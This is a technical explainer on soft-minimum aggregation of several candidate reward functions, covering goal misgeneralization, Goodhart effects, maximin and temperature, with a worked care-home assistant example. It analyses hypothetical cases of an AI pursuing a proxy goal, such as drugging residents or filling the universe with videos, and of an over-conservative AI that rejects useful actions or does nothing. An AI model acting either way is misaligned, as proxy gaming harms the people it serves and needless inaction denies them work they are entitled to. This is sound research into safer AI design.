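# Over-conservatism, inaction and temperature in soft-minimum reward aggregation

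## What is combined, and why take a minimum?

Soft-minimum reward aggregation is a method for choosing actions when an AI system has several plausible readings of its goal and cannot tell which is right. The system scores each available action under every reading, then combines the scores into one number that is closer to the lowest score than a plain average would be. A parameter called the temperature sets how close. If the combined number is near the average, a large gain under some readings can outweigh a disaster under another. Keeping it near the lowest score makes the system avoid almost everything that any reading counts as harmful, but a single mistaken reading can then make it reject useful actions, which is called over-conservatism. In the extreme case, the system does nothing.

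The readings being combined are reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each action or its outcome, and the system looks for actions with high numbers. Designers seldom write one out in full. They usually supply examples from a limited range of situations and let training fill in the rest, and more than one function often fits the examples.

### How one goal becomes several

Most human concepts are bundles of features that happen to go together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as its example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain accompanied it. Then medicine advanced enough that a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Doctors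 now generally use brain death instead, and a technology for rebuilding brains would require changing the definition again.

Franklin and colleagues call it model splintering when conditions change so much that features that used to occur together no longer do, and a concept that depended on them loses its clear meaning. A reward that depends on such a concept can then be extended to the new conditions in several ways, all of which agree about the old cases.

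Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, gave a starker example on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Imagine an AI trained on videos of happy people, with videos of sad people earning less reward. Both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" fit this training data, but the second fits slightly better because the reward was attached to the videos. An AI that pursued the second goal with enough power would fill the universe with videos. Studying the same videos for longer would not separate the two goals. Armstrong hopes that a system with a good model of the world would at least come up with the first goal as a possibility, because tying the videos to actual people is much simpler than tying them to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proved.

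Each of these extensions is a candidate reward, or candidate for short. Candidate i gives an action the score u_i and has a weight p_i, which measures how plausible the candidate is. The weights add up to one.

Ordinary training tends to settle on one candidate without any sign that there were others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

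Getting a system to produce both takes extra work and data. In Armstrong's example, each image shows either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve and stroke would also distinguish the two classes, so there are hundreds of possible rules. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show which features can occur separately, and so which candidates are worth keeping. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper from Armstrong's company Aligned AI, describes one such existing technique, in which a single model has several output heads. Training penalises the heads for sharing information in their predictions on unlabelled data, which pushes each head towards a different feature.

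Something similar happens by accident in the training of language models. Developers commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. When all ten scored the same answer to the question of who created Superman, the scores varied widely. These disagreements come largely from limited data and randomness in training, so they are weaker than the difference between a goal of happy humans and a goal of videos of happy humans. Ten such models could also agree because they share a misconception. Still, a developer with ten scores for one answer has to combine them, and the same rules are available.

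### Why one wrong candidate matters

A proxy is a reward that tracks what people want in familiar situations but may not do so elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse searching mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". In most training mazes both goals lead to the same behaviour, so a mouse that heads for the corner misses almost no reward, and training does little to correct it.

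A proxy may do no harm while the system optimising it is weak. Strong optimisation is more dangerous because searching for the highest proxy score also favours cases where the proxy overstates true value. The resulting loss of true value is called the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

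A proxy can be wrong about only one outcome and still lead an agent to choose the worst one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two ways of turning only one train, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0, an agent that maximises the proxy will crash the trains.

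Cross and colleagues prove a general version for any finite set of outcomes, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. If people do not value all outcomes equally and rate none of them a perfect 1, then a proxy that is wrong about a single outcome can be catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation drives true value to its minimum. The theorem establishes only that such proxies exist, not how often training would produce one. A mistake about a mediocre outcome would do no damage if the outcome still looked mediocre.

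### Mixing the candidates

Sometimes people can tell the system which candidate they meant. When no further evidence can decide between the candidates, Armstrong proposes that the system maximise a conservative mix of them. In the AXRP interview, he gives the example of adding up the logarithms of the candidates' scores.

Some invented numbers show why the logarithm matters. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit can make either one person happy or ten videos of happy people. If the AI maximises the plain sum of happy people and videos, it makes 1,000 videos and no happy people. If it maximises the sum of the logarithms, it splits the resources evenly and produces 50 happy people and 500 videos. The split would be the same if each unit could make a million videos. Each doubling of a score adds the same amount to the total, while a score close to zero lowers the total without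 limit, so the AI never gains by abandoning either candidate. Half the resources are wasted from the people's point of view, but 50 of them are happy instead of none.

Armstrong calls the conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method", and says that it does not really work for candidates that are strictly opposed. A goal of making paperclips mixes easily with a goal of human flourishing, since the system can produce some of both, but a goal that counts suffering as good does not. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a milder example, in which one candidate rewards a high bank balance and the other rewards a low one, so no change in the balance improves both.

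Logarithms also have a practical drawback because they are defined only for positive numbers, and a candidate under which an action is harmful would naturally give it a negative score. The three rules below accept scores of either sign.

The weighted average multiplies each candidate's score by its weight and adds up the results: Σ p_i u_i. The hard minimum ignores the weights and takes the lowest score that any candidate gives. Choosing the action whose lowest score is highest is called maximin. The soft minimum lies between the two:

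−T log( Σ p_i exp(−u_i / T) )

Here T is the temperature, measured in the same units as the reward. The formula turns each score into an exponential that grows rapidly as the score falls, averages these exponentials using the weights, and converts the result back into units of reward. Low scores therefore count for more than their weights. A temperature near zero gives the hard minimum, and a very large one gives the weighted average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* for language models trained against an uncertain reward model. They show that the average and the minimum, which developers had treated as separate rules of thumb, are its two limits.

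The usual argument for leaning towards the minimum is that it guards against errors in individual reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out that if one reward model in a group overestimates some answers, averaging will not stop a language model from exploiting the error, even when the other reward models are accurate. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model in the group does not overestimate those answers. They add that the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

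*RVPO*, a paper from Apple, addresses a related problem in which the scores stand for separate requirements on one answer, such as safety and formatting. A very high score on one requirement can cancel out a critical failure on another. The paper also uses a soft minimum to fix this, and tests it with up to 17 scores at once. Its setting is easier in one respect, because the developers want all of the requirements met. When the scores come from rival candidates, some of the candidates are wrong, and whatever the system gives up to satisfy those brings no benefit.

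A minimum also has a mathematical advantage: if the true reward is on the list of candidates, an action's true value can never be lower than its hard minimum. This holds even if the system doesn't know which candidate is true and has no sensible weights for them. An average gives no such guarantee, but the minimum's guarantee depends on what is on the list. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong notes that if an AI's target includes only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two quantities will make it care about human happiness. Armstrong also argues there that a carefully built average is likely to be safer than a minimum, while Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, denies that averaging fully defeats the Goodhart effect.

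### A care-home assistant

Suppose a care home uses an AI assistant to keep its residents happy. In all the assistant's training examples, residents who said they were happy also smiled a lot and had a good deal of control over their day. The examples therefore fit three candidate rewards: reported happiness (A), observed smiling (B) and residents' control over their day (C). The assistant has no reason to prefer one, so each has a weight of one third.

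It has four options. It can do nothing, which is the baseline that every candidate scores as zero. It can make a token gesture, such as wishing everyone a good morning. It can introduce a new activity schedule, which most residents would enjoy but which would give them slightly less choice about when to do things. Or it can put mood-altering drugs in the food, after which residents smile and say they are happy but have very little control over anything. The scores are invented and assume that a point is worth the same under each candidate.

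| Option | A | B | C | Weighted average | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token gesture | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New activity schedule | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.83 | −0.5 |
| Mood drugs in the food | 10 | 10 | −12 | 2.67 | −12 |

An assistant that maximises the average picks the drugs. Their score is (10 + 10 − 12) / 3, or about 2.67, more than three times that of the schedule, because the gains of 10 under A and B outweigh the loss of 12 under C. This is the Goodhart effect again. A and B were good proxies as long as nobody could produce smiles and cheerful reports directly, which the drugs do.

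An assistant that uses the hard minimum picks the token gesture, the only option with a positive score in every column, because it is sure to do a little good whichever candidate is right. It correctly ranks the drugs last, but it also ranks the schedule below doing nothing because the schedule loses half a point under C. If A is the true reward, the residents receive a benefit of 0.1 instead of 2.

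The hard minimum rejects both the drugs and the schedule because both score negative under C, although the drugs' loss is 24 times as large. A soft minimum can accept the schedule and still reject the drugs, but only at some temperatures. At T = 1 the schedule scores 0.33, which beats the token gesture, and the drugs score −10.9. At T = 0.1 the drugs are still far below zero, but the schedule scores −0.39, which is worse than doing nothing. A designer who lowers the temperature to make sure the drugs are blocked may therefore block the schedule too. The training examples don't show how low the temperature can safely go, because A, B and C agreed on all of them.

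## Why can a hard minimum favour doing nothing?

In the care-home example, the most cautious assistant would have done nothing if it could not have made the token gesture of wishing everyone a good morning. A hard minimum favours doing nothing whenever every useful action scores worse than inaction under at least one candidate reward function.

### The unanimity condition

If every candidate scores inaction as zero, then the lowest of those scores is zero too. Another action a beats inaction only if

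min_i u_i(a) > 0

The hard minimum ranks an action by its lowest score under any candidate. Inaction scores zero, so an action ranks above it only if it scores above zero under every candidate. An action that gains a million under each of nine candidates but loses 0.001 under the tenth ranks below inaction. An action that scores exactly zero under one candidate and above zero under the rest ties with inaction. A designer can break such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, but an action with even a tiny loss under one candidate still ranks below inaction.

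No action can meet the condition when two candidates are exact opposites, with scores R and −R. The lower score is always −|R|, so every action on which they differ scores below zero, even if ten other candidates give it high scores. In the bank-balance example from the AXRP interview, the AI could not earn or spend any money.

Exact opposites are a special case. Suppose the agent has a finite list of actions and may choose between them at random, with each candidate scoring a gamble by its expected value. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, then implies that nothing beats inaction exactly when there are weights q_i for which

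Σ q_i u_i(a) ≤ 0 for every action a

The agent does nothing if some set of weights q_i on the candidates makes inaction the best choice on average, and these weights can be unrelated to the plausibilities p_i. For R and −R, equal weights meet this condition because the two scores always cancel out. In the care home without the token gesture, putting all the weight on C (residents' control over their day) meets it.

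Adding a candidate to the list can lower an action's hard minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose a designer adds candidate D, which rewards quiet corridors and gives the morning greeting −0.01. The greeting now fails too, so the assistant does nothing. If each candidate had an independent 90% chance of approving some good action, ten candidates would all approve it about 35% of the time, and fifty would do so about 0.5% of the time. Real candidates fit the same training examples, so they should agree more often than that. Even so, a longer list leaves fewer actions that pass, yet the designer has a reason to make the list long, because the minimum's guarantee holds only if the true reward is on it.

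A candidate's plausibility does not affect the hard minimum, because the weights p_i do not appear in it. Suppose the list includes the absurd goal of leaving the dust in the corridors undisturbed, with a weight of one in a billion. This candidate blocks any action that involves walking down a corridor, just as it would with a weight of one half. Shrinking its scores doesn't help, because a thousandth of −0.5 is −0.0005, which is still below zero. To end the veto, the designer has to take the candidate off the list.

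### Inaction, token actions and drastic action

Strict inaction occurs when no action passes the unanimity test. The agent then stays with the baseline, but the world may still change. For example, if a fire breaks out in the care home, candidate D would veto the fire alarm unless the fire would be noisier than the alarm.

Token actions have a different cause. When at least one action passes, the agent takes the one with the highest minimum, which may be tiny, like the greeting's 0.1. This looks much like inaction, but giving the agent a better option can fix it. If the home's boiler breaks in winter and a repair scores 5, 4 and 3 under A, B and C, the assistant orders the repair. A hard minimum does not penalise large effects in themselves, so the agent will make an enormous change if it scores highly under every candidate.

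A hard minimum can favour drastic action when the candidates do not all score inaction as zero. Suppose reported happiness (A) and observed smiling (B) each give the home's present state a score of 5, while C gives it −20 because residents have so little say in their day. The assistant could end every fixed routine, including meals and medication rounds. Residents would gain some control and lose a lot of happiness.

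| Option | A | B | C | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (original scores) | 5 | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| End all routines (original scores) | −9 | −9 | −10 | −10 |
| Do nothing (measured from the baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End all routines (measured from the baseline) | −14 | −14 | 10 | −14 |

On the original scores, the assistant ends the routines, because −10 is better than −20. Measured from the baseline, the same action scores −14, and the assistant leaves the routines alone. The two options rank the same way under each candidate in both halves of the table, and only the zero points differ. The tendency towards inaction therefore depends on a shared baseline, and choosing that baseline is a separate problem.

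### Using the minimum to limit impact

Sometimes a designer wants an AI that does little. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) starts from the danger that a powerful AI might drastically change the world in pursuit of its goals. Low-impact AI is meant to give such a system a reason to avoid such changes simply because their impact is large.

The hard minimum can produce similar behaviour without measuring the size of a change. It suits a designer who doesn't know which reward is right but is confident that it belongs to some set. The designer shifts each candidate reward so that immediate shutdown has an expected score of zero. The AI then picks the policy (a plan for what to do in each situation) whose lowest expected score across the candidates is highest. It departs from shutdown only if it expects no candidate's score to fall below zero. An AI with both of Armstrong's goals on its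 list, happy humans and videos of happy humans, would not fill the universe with videos, because that would score far below zero on the first goal. If the set contains a pair such as R and −R, the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down, but it will not make things worse in expectation under any candidate.

This protection depends on what the AI knows. If the nurses know that a resident has a peanut allergy and the AI does not, the AI may expect a peanut dessert to benefit everyone. The designer would have to give the AI all the relevant knowledge people have, and nobody can write all of that down.

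Because the AI compares whole policies, it can sometimes use future evidence to escape a deadlock. For example, a resident's brother asks to visit. One candidate gives 5 for letting him in and −5 for turning him away, and the other gives the reverse, so the hard minimum rejects both actions. But a note from the resident will arrive shortly, and whichever candidate is right, the note has an 80% chance of pointing to the correct action. Following the note has an expected score of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 under both candidates, so that policy passes. But the AI has to commit to it before reading the note. If it decides afresh afterward, it rejects both actions again, because the hard minimum does not weight candidates by plausibility, even though the note has made one more plausible than the other.

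One objection to this design is that if a constant offset puts all of one candidate's scores far below the others, that candidate always supplies the minimum. The AI then devotes its resources to raising that candidate's score and neglects the others. Setting every candidate's score to zero at shutdown removes the offset, but a milder form of the problem remains because some candidates are harder to satisfy than others.

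Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, and raising a candidate's score by one point takes 1 unit for candidate X and 99 for candidate Y. The minimum is highest when both gains are equal, so the AI spends 1 unit on X and 99 on Y, and each gains one point. An AI that maximised a sum of logarithms, as in Armstrong's conservative mix, would split the resources evenly, giving X 50 points and Y about half a point. The hard minimum's split also depends on how each candidate's scores are scaled. If the designer multiplied Y's scores by 99, the AI would divide its resources evenly too. Rescaling a candidate can change which action the AI chooses among those that pass the unanimity test, but not which actions pass.

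### Harsanyi's objection

Economists and philosophers have argued about maximin since the mid-twentieth century, mostly as a rule for people who do not know what will happen to them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He called this situation the original position and argued that people in it would use maximin.

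*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues against maximin with an example. You live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death. Maximin therefore requires you to stay, however small the chance of a crash and however much you want the better job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

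Suppose the poor job scores 0, the good job 10 and death −1,000, and the chance of a crash is one in a million. The average score for going to Chicago is about 9.999, while its minimum is −1,000. Making the flight a million times safer would not change the minimum. The decision would reverse only if the probability of a crash were exactly zero. Harsanyi regards this discontinuity as the basic fault in maximin. The care-home assistant has the same fault, because a candidate with a weight of one in a billion can completely block an action until a designer takes it off the list, when it loses all influence.

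Harsanyi also denies that maximin lets anyone avoid judgements of probability. If you can choose between receiving $100 if a politician wins an election and $100 if the politician loses, your choice shows which result you consider at least as likely as the other. Similarly, a person who follows maximin behaves as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly certain.

In the care home example, the assistant prefers the token gesture, worth 0.1, to the schedule, which scores 2, 1 and −0.5. An assistant that maximised the average would make the same choice only if it gave C a weight of at least 70% and split the rest equally between A and B, but the example treats all three readings as equally plausible. If the schedule scored 1,000 under both A and B, the hard minimum would still reject it, whereas an assistant that maximised the average would do so only if it gave C a weight of over 99.9%.

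A common reply is that ignoring probabilities makes sense when nobody has a sound basis for estimating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls agreed maximin is a poor general guide to choices under uncertainty, and defended it only under three conditions. There must be little or no basis for estimating probabilities. The option that maximin selects must be acceptable, so that gains beyond it matter comparatively little. The alternatives must risk outcomes that people could not accept. Harsanyi's examples show that maximin is often irrational, but not that it always is. Someone who crosses a street has a fair idea of the risk and will make many similar choices, whereas people in the original position choose once and can never renegotiate.

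The condition about probabilities fits the choice between candidates fairly well. The training examples cannot distinguish A, B and C, so a weight of one third each is little more than a convention, and it depends on how the candidates are listed. If the designer splits B into two nearly identical candidates, one for smiles in the morning and one for smiles in the afternoon, equal weights give smiling half of the total. The average score of the mood drugs then rises from 2.67 to 4.5 without any new evidence. The hard minimum stays at −12 however many near-copies of B are on the list.

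Missing probabilities are not enough to justify maximin, though, and Rawls later thought this condition played only a minor role. The other two conditions support rejecting the drugs, which would be a disaster under C, and accepting the modest but tolerable result of the token gesture. The hard minimum also rejects the schedule, but the two conditions don't support this, because the schedule's worst outcome is a slight loss of choice that residents could easily live with.

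A separate defence of maximin appeals to fairness. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, says that maximin as a standard for distributing goods and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and defends the first without relying on the second. Harsanyi rejects maximin as a standard for distributing goods too. He imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Giving priority to the worst-off means treating the patient with cancer. The AI that spent 99 of its 100 units on Y made a similar choice with less justification, because the patients are both people with a claim to care, whereas X and Y are competing guesses about a goal. If Y is a wrong guess, a low score for Y harms nobody and the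 99 units are wasted.

### Pessimism in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also tried worst-case rules in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. These agents had a fixed reward but were uncertain about the outcomes of their actions. The calculation has the same form, with possible outcomes in place of candidates.

The worst case can be a sensible guide in such settings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example by Matthias Heger with two policies. Excluding a later reward common to both, one policy earns 311 on average but may earn as little as 44, and the other always earns 310. Choosing by the worst case lowers the average reward by one point and raises the minimum by 266.

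Heger turned the idea into a learning method in 1994. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the future reward from taking each action in each situation, and moves the estimate up or down with experience. In Heger's version, the agent keeps the lower of its old estimate and the value suggested by its latest experience. The estimates can only fall, so any drop caused by a single piece of bad luck is permanent.

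In 2003, Gaskett tested Heger's method in a cliff world, a simple simulation in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Chance partly determined the results of its moves, and the agent always took the action with the highest estimate. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett found the method so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Gaskett then tried a compromise with a setting between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent assumes it will take the best available action at the next step, as in ordinary Q-learning, and at 1 it assumes it will take the worst. At 0.5 the agent was still as pessimistic as Heger's, but it sometimes reached the goal, which Heger's did not.

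If every route to the goal carries some chance of a fall, the worst case counts against all of them, as in Harsanyi's example. But one small simulated world cannot show how often a hard minimum over candidate rewards would fail. García and Fernández consider the worst-case criterion too restrictive in general because it counts severe events so rare that they may never occur. They describe a later refinement by Heger that ignores outcomes less likely than a chosen threshold.

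Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply a similar cut-off to an idealised agent that is uncertain how its world works. The agent includes possible models of the world, from most to least probable, until they account for more than a set share of its belief, such as 95%. It then takes the worst case over those models alone. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it also hands some of its decisions to a mentor.

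The same cut-off would remove absurd candidates in the care home. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 50%, 30% and 17%, and the dust candidate has the remaining 3%. With a share of 95%, the assistant includes A, B and C and ignores the dust. At 99%, the dust candidate regains its full veto. At 75%, the assistant includes only A and B, and the mood drugs have the highest worst case over those two, at 10. A small change in the share can therefore take the assistant from rejecting a harmless schedule to drugging the residents. A soft minimum has no such cut-off. Even an unlikely candidate keeps a veto, but only over losses beyond a threshold that rises as its weight falls.

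## What does the temperature change?

The temperature T sets how large a loss under one candidate has to be before no gain under the others can make up for it. It also sets how much those gains are worth. Both effects follow from the formula for the soft minimum:

S = −T log( Σ p_i exp(−u_i / T) )

Here log is the natural logarithm, and u_i and p_i are candidate i's score and weight. The temperature affects S only when the candidates give an action different scores. If they all give it the same score, S equals that score at any temperature, so the care-home assistant's token gesture is always worth 0.1.

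### From the lowest score to the average

To see what happens at low temperatures, call the lowest score m and take it outside the logarithm:

S = m − T log( Σ p_i exp(−(u_i − m) / T) )

None of the exponents is now positive, so the sum is at most 1. It is also at least p_m, the weight of the candidate that gives the lowest score. S therefore lies between m and m + T log(1/p_m), and it approaches m as T falls to zero. For the mood drugs, m is −12 and p_m is one third, so at T = 1 the soft minimum is at most 1.1 above −12.

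*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) proves the same limit for gambles and notes that outcomes with zero probability do not affect it. At any temperature above zero, however, a candidate's influence shrinks gradually as its weight falls.

This removes the jump that Harsanyi regarded as the basic fault in maximin. With the scores and odds used earlier for his Chicago example, an agent using the soft minimum accepts the job at temperatures above about 86. If flying were a million times safer, that threshold would fall to about 38.

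At high temperatures, u_i/T is small, and exp(−u_i/T) is close to 1 − u_i/T + u_i²/(2T²). Let μ be the weighted average of the scores and σ² their variance, the weighted average of their squared distances from μ. Averaging the exponentials gives about 1 − μ/T + (μ² + σ²)/(2T²). Taking the logarithm, keeping terms up to 1/T², and multiplying by −T leaves

S ≈ μ − σ²/(2T)

At high temperatures, the soft minimum is thus the average minus a penalty for disagreement, and doubling the temperature halves the penalty. This expansion is a classical result for a single gamble. Hanetho (2026) proves in *Restricted Entropic and Quadratic Hedging in the Small-Risk-Aversion Limit* that it holds across a set of trading strategies at once, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/T². The result needs to cover all the strategies at once because the best strategy changes with the temperature.

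An action's soft minimum never falls as the temperature rises between the two limits, which follows from a theorem in *The Relative Entropy of Expectation and Price* (2025). It rises much more for some actions than for others. The new activity schedule's soft minimum rises from −0.5 to 0.83, while the drugs' rises from −12 to 2.67 and passes the schedule's at a temperature in between.

Some developers use the average minus a multiple of the variance as a rule in its own right. Hahami and colleagues show that it matches the soft minimum exactly if the scores follow a bell curve, but can fall below the lowest score when the temperature is low. For the drugs at T = 1, it gives about −51, although no candidate scores them below −12. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small groups of reward models, because a handful of samples gives little information about the finer shape of a distribution.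 With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

That reason does not apply to a designer who has listed the candidates and their weights. The shortcut also penalises an action for the chance of an unusually high score. Suppose an action scores 100 under one of three equally weighted candidates and zero under the other two. At T = 10 the soft minimum gives 4.1, but the shortcut gives −78, so the agent would rather do nothing than take the action, even though no candidate gives it a negative score.

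### An adversary who pays to change the weights

The soft minimum can also be written as a contest. Imagine an adversary who wants an action to look bad and can replace the weights p_i with other weights q_i. If the change were free, the adversary would put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the hard minimum. To get the soft minimum, charge the adversary T times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new weights and the old:

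KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i)

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of weights are identical and positive otherwise. Moving all the weight onto candidate i gives a divergence of log(1/p_i), so exaggerating an implausible candidate costs more than exaggerating a plausible one. The claim is that

S = the minimum over q of [ Σ q_i u_i + T · KL(q‖p) ]

To prove it, define a particular set of weights that add up to one:

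q*_i = p_i exp(−u_i / T) / Σ p_j exp(−u_j / T)

Rearranging this gives u_i = S − T log(q*_i / p_i). Substituting that into the adversary's total gives S + T · KL(q‖q*). A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least S, and it equals S only when the adversary chooses q*. Hahami and colleagues reach the same answer with calculus.

For the new schedule at T = 1, the adversary shifts the weights from a third each to 6% for reported happiness (A), 17% for smiling (B) and 77% for residents' control over their day (C). The average score under these weights is −0.09. Adding the 0.42 penalty for changing the weights gives a total of 0.33.

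Under the new weights, a small improvement in C's score raises the soft minimum by 77% of that improvement, while the same improvement in A's score raises it by only 6%. So if the home wanted the assistant to accept the schedule more readily, letting residents opt out of activities would help more than making the activities more fun.

The adversary chooses these weights afresh for each action, and they are not the assistant's beliefs about which candidate is right. For the drugs at T = 1, it gives A and B less than one part in a billion of the weight each. For an action that A scored badly, it would shift the weight to A.

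### The veto threshold

The adversary can always move all the weight onto candidate i for a penalty of T log(1/p_i), so an action's soft minimum can never exceed u_i + T log(1/p_i). The veto threshold is a loss of T log(1/p_i) under candidate i. An action that loses this much or more has a soft minimum below zero, so it ranks below a baseline of zero however much it gains under the other candidates.

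| Candidate's weight | Veto threshold |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.1 T |
| One in a hundred | 4.6 T |
| One in a million | 13.8 T |
| One in a billion | 20.7 T |

When a candidate has a weight of one in a million and T = 1, no gain under the other candidates can offset a loss of 13.8 under that one. Even if every other candidate scored the action at a trillion, the agent would still prefer to do nothing. Making a candidate a thousand times less plausible adds only 6.9 T to the loss the agent will tolerate under it.

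With a soft minimum at T = 1, the absurd candidate that rewards undisturbed dust no longer blocks every walk down a corridor. Its weight is one in a billion, so a loss of 0.5 under it has almost no effect. If its scores were 50 times as large, the loss would be 25, enough to block the walk again. A designer can therefore leave odd candidates on the list, but has to check the scale of their scores as well as their weights.

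Several candidates can also block an action together when none of them could do so alone. If candidates with weights p_i assign the action losses L_i, they block it whenever Σ p_i exp(L_i/T) over those candidates is at least 1. A single candidate with a weight of 5% needs a loss of 3 T to block an action. Ten such candidates need a loss of only 0.69 T each, the same as one candidate with a weight of 50%.

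Splitting a candidate into near-copies therefore changes nothing as long as the copies divide its original weight among them. If the designer instead weights every entry equally, splitting B in two reduces C's weight from a third to a quarter and raises C's veto threshold from 1.1 T to 1.4 T.

### Why large gains stop counting

Suppose an action gains G under candidates that hold half the weight and changes nothing under the rest. Its soft minimum is −T log(½ + ½ exp(−G/T)), where T is the temperature. This equals 0.38 T when G = T and 0.64 T when G = 3T, and it approaches 0.69 T as G grows without limit. Increasing G beyond a few multiples of the temperature therefore adds almost nothing to the soft minimum.

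The schedule shows the same effect. At T = 1 its soft minimum is 0.33. Raising its scores under A and B from 2 and 1 to 1,000 each would lift the soft minimum only to 0.60, because its score under C would still be −0.5. Gains that every candidate shares do not level off this way, so an action that scored 1,000 under all three would have a soft minimum of 1,000.

Some researchers regard this levelling off as a defect. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) compares several ways of transforming an agent's scores on different objectives before adding them up. One replaces each score x with 1 − exp(−x), which ranks actions exactly as a soft minimum with equal weights and T = 1 does. The transformed score can never exceed 1, but it can fall without limit. The researchers wanted an agent that would keep responding to gains, so they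 also designed a function that treats losses the same way but replaces a gain x with log(x + 1).

Smith and colleagues' function has no veto threshold, because its logarithm grows without limit. With two equally weighted candidates, a soft minimum at T = 1 rejects any action that loses more than 0.69 under one of them, however much it gains under the other. Smith and colleagues' function accepts a loss of 2 in exchange for a gain of about 600, and a loss of 3 for a gain of about 200 million. These gains are large, but a candidate that gives an action a large enough score by mistake can still outweigh the loss.

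### The care home at different temperatures

The table gives the soft minimum of each of the assistant's options. Doing nothing scores zero throughout.

| T | Token gesture | New activity schedule | Mood drugs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.39 | −11.89 | Token gesture |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −11.45 | Token gesture |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | −10.90 | Schedule |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.78 | −3.02 | Schedule |
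| 25 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.36 | Schedule |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 2.12 | Drugs |

The assistant chooses the token gesture at temperatures below about 0.6, the schedule from there to about 31, and the drugs above that. If it could not make the token gesture, it would do nothing below about 0.48.

C has an outright veto over the drugs only up to T = 10.9, where its threshold reaches their loss of 12. From there to about T = 21.7, the drugs still rank below doing nothing, but only because their gains under A and B are too small. At T = 15, for instance, they would rank above doing nothing if they scored more than about 14 under both A and B instead of 10. Above 21.7 they do rank above doing nothing, but the assistant still chooses the schedule until T = 31. Without the schedule, it would switch from the token gesture to the drugs at about T = 22.5. A temperature that is safe with one list of options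 may therefore be unsafe with another.

The upper end of the range in which the schedule wins is about 50 times the lower end, but that width comes from the invented numbers. If C scored the drugs at −2 instead of −12, the upper end would fall from 31 to about 2.4.

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies every temperature boundary by ten, because the formula depends on the scores only through u_i/T, apart from the T in front. The schedule would then win at temperatures between about 6 and 310, and without the token gesture the assistant would do nothing below 4.8. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) describes the corresponding measure in finance as "convex, but not positively homogeneous", so multiplying all the scores by ten at a fixed temperature does not multiply the result by ten. At T = 1, for example, it changes the schedule's soft minimum from 0.33 to −3.9.

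A designer who chose T = 1 could therefore get any of the three actions in the same care home, depending on the scale of the scores. With the current scores, the assistant introduces the schedule. With scores ten times as large, it makes the token gesture, and with scores a hundredth of the size, it drugs the residents. No temperature is safe at every scale, so any method for choosing one has to start with the scale of the scores. The boundaries also apply to a single decision and can shift when an agent evaluates many decisions together.

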